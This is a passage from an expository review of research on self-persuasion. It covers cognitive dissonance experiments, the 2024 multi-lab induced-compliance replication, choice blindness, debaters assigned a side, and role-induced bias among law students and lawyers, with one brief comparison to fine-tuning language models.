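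Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues (1996) challenged the idea that dissonance requires bad consequences. In one of their experiments, people tasted an unpleasant drink, wrote privately that they liked it, and threw the paper away, so the statement could not mislead anyone. People who had been free to choose what they wrote still rated the drink more favourably afterwards than people with little choice. Two further experiments, with 20 and 22 participants, also avoided harmful consequences.

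These results favour a return to Festinger's simpler theory, although they come from small samples. People might also feel uncomfortable about writing something dishonest that no one will see, which would fit Steele and Liu's explanation. All these versions predict that people will change their attitudes more when they feel free to refuse, so finding that difference could support dissonance in general but would not show which version is right.

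### Explaining answers one never gave

Someone who argues for higher fees knows that she opposed them an hour ago. Self-perception theory should apply better to people who don't know they have contradicted themselves, and researchers can create this situation with a method called choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most failed to notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

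Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, applied the method to politics. In their first experiment, 140 participants rated their agreement with political statements and said how certain they were. The researchers then showed them some of their answers again, after secretly changing half of these to the opposite position. One group only had to confirm each answer, while the other also had to give reasons for it. The researchers call this confabulation when the answer is false, because people are sincerely explaining an opinion they never expressed. Both groups then rated all the statements again, along with six new ones, and did so once more a week later.

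Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. Their later ratings moved towards the altered answers, and the shift was still present after a week. It was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 participants produced the same results. People who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

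The attitude change among people who only confirmed an answer fits Bem's theory closely. They saw a record of what they had apparently said, had no reason to think anyone had made them say it, and later reported an attitude consistent with it. Dissonance is a less natural explanation, because someone who believes the answer is genuine has no obvious inconsistency to resolve. Some people may have felt that an answer looked wrong and kept quiet to avoid a fuss, but politeness alone would not explain why they gave similar answers a week later.

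The larger change among people who gave reasons suggests that self-persuasion also plays a part. Once they accepted that they supported a policy, they would look for points in its favour, as in biased scanning. Strandberg (2020) likewise concluded in *The malleability of political attitudes* that this kind of reasoning was important to the process. But the length of people's explanations was not related to how much their attitudes changed. Perhaps one reason that suits a person's own concerns is as persuasive as several. Giving a reason may also make an answer easier to remember, so that a participant who recalls it a week later repeats it to be consistent.

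People probably accept a false answer most readily when they didn't feel strongly about the question. Bem's theory predicts this, since such people have little else from which to infer their opinion. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about someone who has campaigned against higher fees, who would notice at once if a form showed her supporting them. It also measured opinions on a questionnaire, so it cannot show whether people voted or acted differently.

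Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study defended positions that someone else had chosen for them. King and Janis's readers also delivered someone else's words, but they knew the script was not theirs, and their opinions changed less than the improvisers' did. Together, the experiments suggest that who wrote the words may matter less than whether people believe the words express their own view and then find reasons for them.

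This partly resembles off-policy training, in which developers fine-tune a language model on text it did not write. The people in the experiment could reject an answer that looked wrong, and did so about half the time. Ordinary fine-tuning has no step that lets the model reject a supplied answer, even one very different from its usual answers.

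## The 39-laboratory replication of 2024

Dissonance theorists and Daryl Bem disagreed about why people move towards a position they have argued for, but both expected people to move more if they had felt free to refuse. Most experiments supporting this prediction had between ten and twenty people in each group. Vaidis and colleagues tested the prediction with nearly 5,000 students in 19 countries and found that freedom to refuse made no detectable difference.

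### Choosing an experiment to repeat

Researchers have run induced-compliance experiments in so many ways that no version is standard. Vaidis and colleagues therefore took a typical experiment and tried to correct its weaknesses, an approach they call constructive replication. They chose the first of Croyle and Cooper's two experiments on the campus alcohol ban. Unusually, Croyle and Cooper had measured attitudes both before and after the essay, and had added a second control group, which argued for its own side, to the usual low-choice one. An experiment with only a low-choice control group can measure the effect of choice but not of the essay itself, because both groups write the counterattitudinal essay.

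Croyle and Cooper's effect was also very large. Vaidis and colleagues convert it to a Cohen's *d* of 2.40, which would mean that the average student who freely argued for the ban moved further than about 99 per cent of the controls. Each group had only ten students, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.40 to 3.37. Even the lower bound is more than three times the typical effect in social psychology. Vaidis and colleagues expected to find the same pattern with a smaller effect.

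The researchers asked students at some of the laboratories about 15 possible policies to find one that students opposed, cared about and would rather argue against. An alcohol ban would not work everywhere because some universities already have one. Most laboratories used higher tuition fees, but the University of Bergen used a harder exam and Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran used classes at 6 a.m.

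The researchers used a neutral essay as a control and accepted students regardless of their opinion of the policy. Not screening students probably mattered little, because hardly any of them wanted higher fees.

The experimenter's role was harder to redesign. In the traditional procedure, the experimenter persuades each participant to write and knows which group the participant is in, so they might unintentionally encourage some participants more than others. Losch and Cacioppo had a computer give all the instructions, but about a quarter of their participants dropped out. Vaidis and colleagues compromised by having the computer explain the task and the experimenter come over once, just before the writing began.

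The study was a Registered Report, so reviewers approved the design and main analyses before data collection began. The researchers calculated that 1,760 students would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting all four differences they planned to test, even if the effect sizes were only 0.20 for choice and 0.25 for the essay. They recruited far more students than that, even though another 23 laboratories signed up and then withdrew, many because of the pandemic.

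### Asking students and telling them

Every student first did an unrelated task, presented as the main study, and then read about the committee and the possible increase in fees. Two groups read instructions to write only arguments in favour of the increase, and a third read instructions to suggest other policies for a future committee to examine. Each student then called the experimenter, who asked whether the instructions were clear.

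In one of the two groups writing in favour of higher fees, the experimenter told each student to begin. In the other, and in the neutral group, the experimenter said that "your participation is completely voluntary" and asked whether the student was willing. Students who agreed signed a form acknowledging that they would receive their payment or course credit whether or not they wrote anything. They also ticked a box to say whether the committee could have their arguments. If a student in these two groups hesitated, the experimenter repeated that it was up to them. If a student in the first group hesitated, the experimenter gave a fairly mild instruction: "We would like you to complete the task."

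The researchers recruited 4,898 students and analysed the ratings of 3,822. The largest group they excluded was the 525 students who would not be at the same university the following year, and so would not have to pay the higher fees. They also excluded the 411 who had guessed the study's purpose and 112 whose sessions had been disturbed, for example by a telephone call or a computer crash. They dropped the whole laboratory at Sultan Qaboos University in Oman because 40 of its 76 otherwise eligible students refused to write the essay, which took its losses past a limit the researchers had set in advance. The Tehran laboratory lost its neutral group because of an error in its materials.

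### What the students reported

The table shows the average answers. The row for change covers only the roughly 2,700 students who rated the policy twice, so it does not exactly match the difference between the two rows above it.

| | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to write | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
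| Support for the policy beforehand (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The experimenter's script made students who could refuse feel freer to do so than students who were ordered to write the essay (*d* = 0.77). It also seems to have affected what they did. Eleven per cent of the students who could refuse either declined to write the essay or wrote something that did not follow the instructions, compared with 6 per cent of those ordered to write.

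But the two groups' attitudes were practically identical. The difference in their final ratings was *d* = −0.03, slightly opposite to the prediction, and the difference in how much their attitudes changed was *d* = 0.02. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the second figure is 0.11, about a fifth of a point on the 9-point scale. The effect of choice in Croyle and Cooper's experiment would be well over a point on this scale.

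Students who freely wrote in favor of the policy gave higher final ratings than students who freely wrote a neutral essay (*d* = 0.26), and they moved further from their first rating (*d* = 0.31). These differences are small, and the students who wrote for the policy remained firmly opposed to it.

Vaidis and colleagues checked whether these results depended on how they had analysed the data. The pattern was the same when they averaged four questions about the policy instead of using one, and when they excluded the 390 students who had refused to write the essay or ignored its instructions, as earlier researchers would have done. Filling in the first questionnaire did not seem to affect the results. The effects did not vary significantly between laboratories, although the test came fairly close to significance (*p* = 0.07), and most laboratories' samples were too small to be very informative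 on their own.

### What the neutral essay leaves open

Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the effect of the essay may support Festinger's original idea that inconsistency itself produces dissonance, to which the role of choice was added later. The students who argued for higher fees contradicted their own opinion, but they also searched for points in favour, as in biased scanning, and could have inferred a milder opinion from having just defended the policy. The request for favourable arguments also hinted at the answer a researcher might want. None of this applied to the students who suggested topics for a future committee, so the 0.53-point difference could come from any or several of these causes.

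The lack of a choice effect narrows the possible explanations a little. It is hard to reconcile with Bem's theory, because an essay that someone was free to refuse is better evidence of a sincere opinion than one written under orders. It is also hard to reconcile with Festinger's original theory, because an order is a reason for writing, and in his formula each such reason reduces dissonance. A defender could reply that being told to begin by a polite researcher is hardly a reason at all. The result is easier to reconcile with self-persuasion, because people can find an argument convincing whether or not they volunteered to think of it. They can also want to please the researcher in either case, so that explanation fits more easily too.

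Two kinds of control group that the 2024 study did not use could separate some of these explanations. In one, students would read another student's arguments for higher fees and write nothing, so they would see the arguments without contradicting their own opinion. In the other, students would write one sentence saying that they support the increase, which would contradict their opinion but require hardly any arguments. Janis and King used the first kind of comparison, and Harmon-Jones and colleagues used something close to the second when they had people write that they liked an unpleasant drink.

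The existing data may still help, because raters scored how persuasive each student's arguments were, from 1 to 4. Vaidis and colleagues did not analyse these scores in their article. If students persuaded themselves, those with better arguments should have changed their attitudes more. Even that pattern would be ambiguous, because students who already had some sympathy for higher fees would probably have found it easier to write a good case.

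### Discomfort without a matching change of mind

Students who argued for the policy felt somewhat more uncomfortable than the neutral writers (*d* = 0.22) and considerably more conflicted (*d* = 0.58). Freedom to refuse made no difference to either feeling. Vaidis and colleagues take the discomfort as evidence against a purely self-perception account, which does not involve discomfort. One would also expect the discomfort if inconsistency alone causes dissonance. However, arguing for something one dislikes can feel unpleasant simply because it is difficult, and discomfort can accompany a change of attitude without causing it.

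The researchers looked for signs that discomfort caused the change. If it did, the difference in attitude between neutral writers and policy writers should shrink when the two groups are compared at equal levels of discomfort. Instead it grew from 0.46 of a point to 0.51, and to 0.63 when they took account of feeling conflicted. Among students who had freely argued for the policy, those who felt worst were the least favourable to it afterwards.

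This does not look like people changing their minds to relieve an unpleasant feeling, but it doesn't rule that out. The students reported their feelings after rating the policy, so those who had changed their attitudes may already have felt better, as in Elliot and Devine's experiments. The analysis also used final ratings, not changes in rating. The students most opposed to higher fees probably found the essay most unpleasant and also gave the lowest final ratings, whatever effect the essay had on their attitudes. Vaidis and colleagues had not planned these analyses or designed the study to trace the role of emotion, and they interpret both analyses cautiously.

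### How free the low-choice students felt

In the same journal, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that the study had not compared students who felt free with students who didn't. According to Sleegers and colleagues, replying for the replication team, the Harmon-Joneses' main evidence was the low-choice group's average rating of 4.44 for feeling free to decline. This is close to the midpoint of the scale and higher than in the earlier studies the Harmon-Joneses had selected for comparison. If these students felt moderately free, they may also have experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes for the same reason as everyone else.

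As the objection predicts, both groups who argued for the policy felt equally uncomfortable, and their attitudes moved equally far and further than the neutral group's. Sleegers and colleagues replied with a larger comparison, of 61 earlier studies that had reported perceived choice. The low-choice students in the replication did feel freer than most of their predecessors. But in nine of the earlier studies the low-choice group had felt freer still, and researchers had interpreted all nine as supporting dissonance theory.

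That reply shows that earlier researchers didn't regard moderate freedom as a problem when their results came out as expected. It may still be a problem, since those nine results could be false positives. The harder question for dissonance theory is how much freedom is enough. Some theorists have held that attitude change increases steadily with perceived choice, in which case a gap of two points on a 9-point scale should have produced some difference. Others have held that perceived choice only needs to pass a certain threshold.

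The replication can't rule out an effect of choice that appears once people feel free enough, because many students given mild orders may have passed that threshold. To take invented figures, suppose that 90 per cent of the free students and 65 per cent of the others felt free enough to experience dissonance, and that dissonance moved each of them by 0.6 of a point. The two groups would then differ by only 0.15 of a point, a *d* of about 0.08, which is within the study's margin of error. With these figures, comparing students who all felt free with students who all felt forced would still give a *d* of only about 0.3, much less than the classic experiments reported.

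Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data using how free each student reported feeling instead of the student's group. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported a lot of freedom had brought their attitudes into line with the essay. They concluded that perceived choice matters, and that the laboratory procedure may no longer control it well. They point out that consent forms now stress that participation is voluntary, and that people are used to nominal choices such as accepting cookies on a website.

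Sleegers and colleagues objected that something else could explain this correlation. Students who feel strongly about fees may be less likely to change their minds and may also feel less free while writing against their own view. The students also rated the policy before reporting how free they had felt, so those who had become more favourable to it may have remembered the essay as more voluntary. Among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer became less favourable to the policy, which dissonance theory does not explain.

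Random assignment provides a check on the correlation. Asking students instead of telling them raised their feeling of freedom by about two points, but the attitudes of those who could refuse moved only 0.03 of a point further. If feeling freer made people change their attitudes more, that difference should have been larger. Pauer and colleagues' result therefore probably reflects, at least in part, which students tend to report feeling free. The students who could refuse were also nearly twice as likely to defy the instructions, so the script seems to have changed more than what they said about their freedom. If it had changed only what they said, Pauer and colleagues' conclusion could still hold.

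### Masks, filler tasks and missing trial runs

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones proposed several other reasons for the result. Students in masks might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, much as Zanna and Cooper's students blamed a pill, or on the experimenter, who in one training video spoke quickly and seemed a little nervous. The unrelated task at the start might have made their opinion of fees seem less important. And perhaps the students should have written a short statement instead of several arguments.

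Sleegers and colleagues replied that if students had misattributed their discomfort to masks, the effect of the essay should have disappeared along with the effect of choice. That follows only if the essay's effect came from dissonance. If students were persuaded by their own arguments, misattribution could have removed the dissonance but not the persuasion. A better reply is that pandemic precautions had been routine for almost a year when most laboratories began, so students were unlikely to find them upsetting.

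Sleegers and colleagues argued that the opening task would have affected both groups equally. But anything that prevented dissonance in both groups would also remove the difference between them, so this argument does not answer the objection. Their stronger argument is that people are nearly always coming from some other activity, such as washing dishes or feeding a baby, and if a short task beforehand can abolish dissonance, it is hard to see when dissonance would occur in ordinary life.

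The suggestion about short statements deserves more attention than the replies gave it. Sleegers and colleagues defended their essays as faithful to Croyle and Cooper, who had asked for "strong and forceful arguments", and pointed out that three paragraphs in five minutes is not long. But whatever Croyle and Cooper did, a short statement would be a cleaner test of dissonance because it gives people less opportunity to persuade themselves. If choice had an effect with short statements but not with longer essays, that would suggest that dissonance and self-persuasion compete.

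*Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* criticizes the lack of any reported trial run of the procedure before it was sent to 39 laboratories. Vaidis and colleagues had tested the essay topics in advance, but they describe no trial of the script. A trial could have shown that students told to write still felt moderately free, and the team could then have used a firmer order. However, several of the laboratories had successfully run dissonance experiments before, and experts in the field had reviewed the plan without asking for a trial.

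Wilson Cyrus-Lai, Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann sided with the replication team in their commentary. As Sleegers and colleagues summarise it, they pointed out that people often blame a failed replication on its setting or on inexperienced researchers, and that neither explanation has much support. In similar projects, results have varied little between laboratories, and researchers with stronger publication records have been no more successful at reproducing effects. Small original studies are noisy, so a large replication that disagrees with them is usually more reliable.

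This is a sensible rule for weighing ten students against nearly 4,000. But it doesn't answer objections to the script, because all the laboratories used the same one. If the order was too gentle, every laboratory would have gotten the same misleading result. Sleegers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also ask whether anyone would have complained about masks or the length of the essays if the classic effect had appeared, which seems unlikely.

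### The older record

How much a single failed replication should count against fifty years of successes depends on the quality of the earlier studies. Sleegers and colleagues searched for published experiments that had varied choice and used a counterattitudinal essay, and listed 104 studies, including their own. In the earlier studies, the average number of people per group ranged from 4.25 to 70, with a median of 13.5. A comparison of two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, which may overestimate the typical effect in social psychology. None of the earlier studies reached that number or registered its plans in advance, and only two had made their data public.

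An experiment with 13 or 14 people in each group has only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.43. If the effects were that size, most experiments should have failed. Since most published results are successes, Sleegers and colleagues conclude that many failures are missing from the literature. The effects could instead have been very large, but the replication makes that hard to believe.

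Meta-analyses of earlier experiments had found larger effects. Vaidis and colleagues cite one by Kenworthy and colleagues (2011), in which induced compliance had an average effect of 0.81, the largest of any dissonance procedure examined. In another, by Kim and colleagues (2014), the average was equivalent to 0.51. The earlier experiments usually used low-choice control groups, so the closest counterpart in the 2024 study is its effect of choice, which was 0.02 or −0.03. Its effect of writing the essay, 0.26 or 0.31, was also smaller than either average.

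A meta-analysis can't average results that nobody has published. In a simple comparison between groups of 13 or 14 people, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed *d* is at least about 0.8. If journals had accepted only significant results from experiments of that size, the published average would be above 0.8 even if the true effect were tiny. The experiments that Kenworthy and colleagues averaged varied in size and design, so their 0.81 doesn't prove that this happened. But because it could have happened, a large average from small studies is weak evidence of a large effect.

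Chapanis and Chapanis had already complained in 1964 that dissonance researchers seldom tested enough people. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones maintain that Robert Wicklund and Jack Brehm dealt with such criticisms in a 1976 book. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the book mainly answered theoretical objections and did not consider sample sizes or preregistration.

### Work since the replication

The dispute has since widened to replications in general. *Valid replications require valid methods* (2025), by Eddie Harmon-Jones, Cindy Harmon-Jones and three colleagues, argues that "messy methods" are a neglected reason why experiments on motivation and emotion fail to replicate. It offers guidelines for original experiments and replications, beginning with how to set up the laboratory room.

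*Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don’t?*, a critical response on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, points out that this explanation should also apply to the original experiments. If a nervous experimenter or a badly arranged room can make an effect disappear, the original researchers should often have failed to find it too. Yet more than 90 per cent of the results in psychology journals have been positive. This is a good argument against using small imperfections to explain away every failure. It is weaker against a specific, testable objection, such as the claim that the low-choice students felt too free. Testing that claim would require another large experiment that gives those students a firmer order.

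Another group plans to use the 2024 data to test whether culture matters. In an older kind of dissonance experiment, people choose between two similar items and afterwards tend to rate the chosen one more highly. Some of these experiments suggest that people who define themselves mainly through their relationships do this less than those who see themselves as independent, although researchers have questioned the method. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* predicts a similar difference for essays, with stronger effects among independent-minded students and in more individualistic countries. Its abstract still has blanks for the results. Culture alone is unlikely to explain why the replication didn't find an effect of choice, because about two-thirds of the laboratories were in western Europe, North America or Australia, where the prediction implies that the effect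 should be strongest.

Buttlar and colleagues, one of whom led the replication, conclude that it does not refute dissonance theory but does show that induced compliance needs revision. They recommend procedures that depend less on choice, including induced hypocrisy and research on people who care about animals but eat meat. The research on meat eaters has passed a registered replication. Recent doubts about *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger and colleagues' 1956 book on a group that expected the world to end, have little bearing on the essay experiments because they concern observations of a single group.

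## Debaters and lawyers assigned a side

The students who argued for higher tuition fees in the 2024 replication had no particular reason to argue well. Competitive debaters want to win, and several times a year they argue for positions they did not pick. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested whether debaters come to believe what they argue. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two held in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and two held online during the pandemic.

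In each debate, two teams of two argue for a motion (the proposition) and two teams argue against it (the opposition). The organisers assign the sides at random, and the debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed them at the start of the tournament, just before the first speech of each debate, and after the hour-long debate but before the adjudicators announced who had won.

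One of the 19 motions expressed regret that the European Union had introduced freedom of movement. To measure factual beliefs, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, where people can cross borders without passport checks. Such a figure would help the proposition, the side arguing for the motion. To measure confidence, they asked how likely the proposition was to do well in the other rooms debating the same motion. They left out the debater's own room, which kept confidence in the case separate from confidence in their own speaking. Debaters also divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigned for free movement, and the researchers donated the money.

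### Paying for accurate answers

A debater who has just prepared a case may answer in character, as an actor might in an interview between scenes. The researchers therefore offered a cash prize, with a better chance of winning for more accurate answers about facts and about the other rooms. If a debater gives a probability of *r* per cent, the chance of winning is

$$w = 1-\left(R-\frac{r}{100}\right)^2$$

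where *R* is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it is false. Someone who thinks a statement is 60 per cent likely, and says so, has a 76 per cent chance of the prize. If they say 80 per cent out of loyalty to their side, their chance falls to 72 per cent.

But the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations cost almost nothing. Someone who shades an answer by five points loses a quarter of a percentage point, worth less than eight cents on the 30-euro prize in Munich and Rotterdam. The payment therefore works well to discourage debaters from staying fully in character, but does little to stop them from leaning slightly toward their assigned side.

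At the online tournaments, the researchers set the prize at either 5 or 50 euros. The larger prize did not reduce the difference between the two sides' factual beliefs, which was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The difference in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the drop was not statistically significant. Some debaters may therefore have overstated their confidence when little money was at stake.

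### How far the two sides moved apart

Before the debaters learned their sides, the future proposition and opposition had the same factual beliefs on average. The table shows how far the proposition's average was above the opposition's after preparation and after the debate.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the proposition's case (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
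| Donations (steps from −4 to +4) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The differences before the debate were 0.26 standard deviations for factual beliefs, 0.23 for confidence and 0.05 for donations. The first two were clearly significant, but the difference in donations was not. It was 0.28 of a step at the in-person tournaments and practically zero online. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question, which was the last and most complicated.

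The difference in donations after the debate was barely significant. In their online appendix, Schwardmann and colleagues repeated the analysis without the debaters who had guessed the hypothesis, and the difference fell to 0.15 of a step and was no longer significant. The differences in factual beliefs and confidence remained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that arguing a side affects what people think is true and which case they think is stronger, but weak evidence that it affects which causes they give money to.

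These figures, like Greenwald's, measure the distance between people assigned to opposite sides. If both sides moved equally, each moved only about 0.13 of a standard deviation from a neutral group's position. The online adjudicators, who answered the same factual questions without taking a side, averaged 54.6, between the proposition's 60.5 and the opposition's 51.5.

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier laboratory studies in which people had to persuade or negotiate. The average effect in those studies was 0.87, compared with 0.18 across their own three measures. They suggest that journals prefer large effects and that laboratory researchers pick topics likely to produce them. The effect clearly depends on the topic. The difference in factual beliefs was 0.83 of a standard deviation on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but −0.28 on seizing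 empty homes during a housing shortage, the opposite of what self-persuasion predicts. Results from any experiment that uses a single issue, such as tuition fees, therefore call for caution.

### After hearing the other side

After an hour of good opposing arguments, the gap between the two sides had not changed by more than chance could explain on any of the three measures, although the study could have missed a modest change. The debaters had been listening, because online the average number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5.

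The debate did reduce disagreement along political lines. Beforehand, debaters whose politics aligned with the proposition gave answers to the factual questions that were 4.6 points more favourable to it than other debaters' answers. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate kept reinforcing people's assigned side but not their politics, since many were arguing against their own leanings.

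At the end of the online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions from the first survey. Debaters' beliefs still favoured the sides they had argued for by 4.1 points, and the result was much the same for debates held the day before. Debaters who wanted to look consistent would have repeated their original answers, so the 4.1 points probably understates how well the effect lasted. But one day is short compared with the six weeks in Watts's essay study.

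### What the lottery adds

The essay studies also assigned people at random, but usually everyone who argued a case argued the same one, so the request could suggest that the case had merit. Debaters know that chance decided their side and that someone else in the room is arguing the other side. They are also used to being assigned a side, so the assignment doesn't draw attention to the purpose of the research. About a fifth of those who tried to guess the purpose came close.

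But random assignment often gives debaters a side they already favour. The difference in attitudes between the two sides therefore includes both debaters who moved away from their own view and debaters who became surer of it, so it does not isolate the effect of counterattitudinal advocacy. Debaters are also unusual in that they practise finding the best case for either side, which might make them harder to persuade than other people or especially good at persuading themselves.

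Dissonance is an unlikely explanation for the result. The lottery gives every debater a strong external justification for arguing their side, and nobody in the room assumes that speakers believe their own case. The two sides' views had also diverged before anyone had spoken, much as Greenwald's students changed how they judged arguments when they expected to write an essay but had not yet written it.

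While preparing, the debaters came up with, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, as biased scanning would predict. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 per cent of the effect on confidence but only 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs. The estimates assume that nothing else made a debater both find more arguments and believe more strongly, which is hard to check. They are also based on the number of arguments and not on how convincing each one was, so they could understate how much the debaters persuaded themselves through arguments.

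### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

Debaters might also benefit from believing their own case. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A sincere speaker does not have to keep two versions of the facts in mind and is less likely to arouse suspicion by hesitating or looking nervous.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this with 288 people who took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn 15 euros by convincing an interviewer face to face that they were among the top two in their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two and was paid for accuracy. Those expecting to persuade an interviewer were about six percentage points (0.31 standard deviations) more confident.

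To test whether confidence helps, the researchers varied it at random. A computer showed each person a coloured ball, which had a 75 per cent chance of being black if the person was in the top two and a 25 per cent chance if not. Some people therefore received encouraging news by luck. Interviewers rated more confident people more highly, even among people who claimed the same confidence aloud, so something in their manner must have been persuasive.

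Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, found a smaller effect with written persuasion. People who had to persuade readers that they had done well in a general-knowledge test later overestimated their scores by 0.65 of a question (0.11 of a standard deviation) more than people who estimated their scores first. When they could check some of their answers, they also tended to pick ones that would give them good news. However, they estimated their scores after writing the persuasive essay, so writing it may have convinced them. The interview experiment is better evidence for Trivers's theory because people's beliefs changed before they had tried to persuade anyone.

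Dissonance theory, unlike the strategic account, does not require an audience. Harmon-Jones and colleagues' participants had nobody to convince when they threw away their notes about the unpleasant drink, so the strategic account cannot easily explain why they came to like it more. Conversely, someone preparing for an interview has not yet contradicted anything, so dissonance theory predicts little change in their attitude. The two theories may describe different situations.

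The debates gave only weak evidence of a strategic benefit from believing one's side. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant by the usual standard. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) found the opposite among American law students in moot courts, which are practice hearings. The students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured whichever side they had drawn, and their legal writing instructors judged the more overconfident ones to be worse advocates. Weaker students may be overconfident because they don't notice the flaws in their case, so this does not prove that believing a case makes people argue it badly, but it fits poorly with a theory that treats believing one's case as an advantage.

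A simpler explanation is that people may come to believe their own side as a by-product of biased scanning, because they forget to allow for how one-sidedly they searched. Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge that their debates cannot distinguish this explanation from the strategic account. An experiment could distinguish them by having everyone prepare the same one-sided case and telling only some participants that they would have to present it.

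### Forty minutes in a mock Supreme Court

Eigen and Listokin's students had typically spent over 30 hours on their cases. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, shows that an assigned role can bias people in far less time. Over six semesters, 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court hearing in groups of three. One student argued for the government, one argued for a trader whose conviction for insider dealing had been overturned on appeal, and one played a judge. Most had no more than half an hour to read and ten minutes to argue. They then anonymously predicted which side would win in the real court.

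Half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with 20 per cent of the trader's advocates and 40 per cent of the judges. Students who had known their side for five days were no more biased than those who learned it in class. The difference of 30 percentage points between the two groups of advocates is not directly comparable to the debaters' seven, because the students had to name a winner, and a small change of opinion can tip an undecided person from one answer to the other. Spamann points out that the result is consistent with 70 per cent of the students being unbiased.

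The students were not paid for accuracy, so some may have kept answering as advocates. Spamann reminded a random half of the students in the last two semesters that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The difference between the two sides was 26 points among advocates who saw the reminder and 31 among those in class who did not. If students had only been keeping up the role, the reminder should have narrowed the gap more. But with only 51 advocates in the reminded group, Spamann could not rule out a sizeable reduction.

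Earlier researchers had found a similar bias in mock negotiations. In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of students bargain over a fictitious lawsuit. Pairs who knew their sides before reading the case file disagreed more about a fair settlement than pairs who learned their sides afterwards, which suggests that a role affects how people take in new evidence. In a 2019 replication, Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner found effects that were about half as large on average (0.65 and 0.39 of a standard deviation, compared with 1.09 and 0.93 in the original study) but still larger than those in the debates.

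### Lawyers with an imaginary client

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, tested whether being assigned a side influences people even when they do no arguing. In their first experiment, members of the public read about Harrison, a finance director on trial for stealing $1.5 million. The story stated outright either that he was guilty or that he was innocent. Participants then learned that they would defend or prosecute him in a game, with bonuses for the best players. A defender's only task was to press the space bar whenever the word "guilty" appeared under Harrison's photograph.

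Participants also read about five good and five bad things Harrison had done, such as returning extra change or stealing a bicycle, and judged whether each reflected his true self. Their assigned side affected their answers about twice as much as whether he was guilty did.

Two later experiments each asked 200 practising lawyers to imagine that one side in a trade-secrets dispute had hired them. Their client was either Harrison West, who had published a book about his former employer's methods, or the chemical company suing him. The lawyers judged West's character without arguing the case. The table shows the average number of acts that people thought reflected the man's true self.

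| | On his side: good acts | On his side: bad acts | Against him: good acts | Against him: bad acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, first experiment | 3.71 | 1.91 | 2.36 | 3.37 |
| Lawyers, first experiment | 3.36 | 2.42 | 2.49 | 3.17 |
| Lawyers, second experiment | 2.97 | 3.11 | 2.36 | 3.21 |

The lawyers thought more highly of West when he was their client. The effect was less than half as large in the second experiment and only just reached statistical significance. In that experiment, lawyers who correctly guessed whether West had stolen the secrets could enter a draw for $200. The prize may have made them more careful, but it did not reward accurate judgements of character. Lawyers in the first experiment, but not the second, were also asked to write about what they would find fulfilling in representing their client.

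Pressing a space bar requires no arguments, so composing a case cannot explain the first experiment's result. This does not contradict King and Janis's evidence that improvising aids self-persuasion. Melnikoff and Strohminger's participants were judging a stranger's deepest character, and those impressions are probably easier to sway than people's opinions about a policy they have to live with.

Another experiment came closer to measuring behaviour. About 300 people expected to make an advertisement for a political candidate, as the campaign manager, or against the candidate, as a rival. They first saw the candidate's answers in a quiz that allowed cheating, and could add up to five cents for each honest report or deduct up to five for each dishonest one. Campaign managers rewarded honesty more than they punished dishonesty (4.3 cents vs. 3.0), while rivals did the reverse (3.6 vs. 4.2).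 A changed opinion of the candidate's character could explain this, but the rivals may simply have enjoyed penalising an opponent.

### Does professional experience help?

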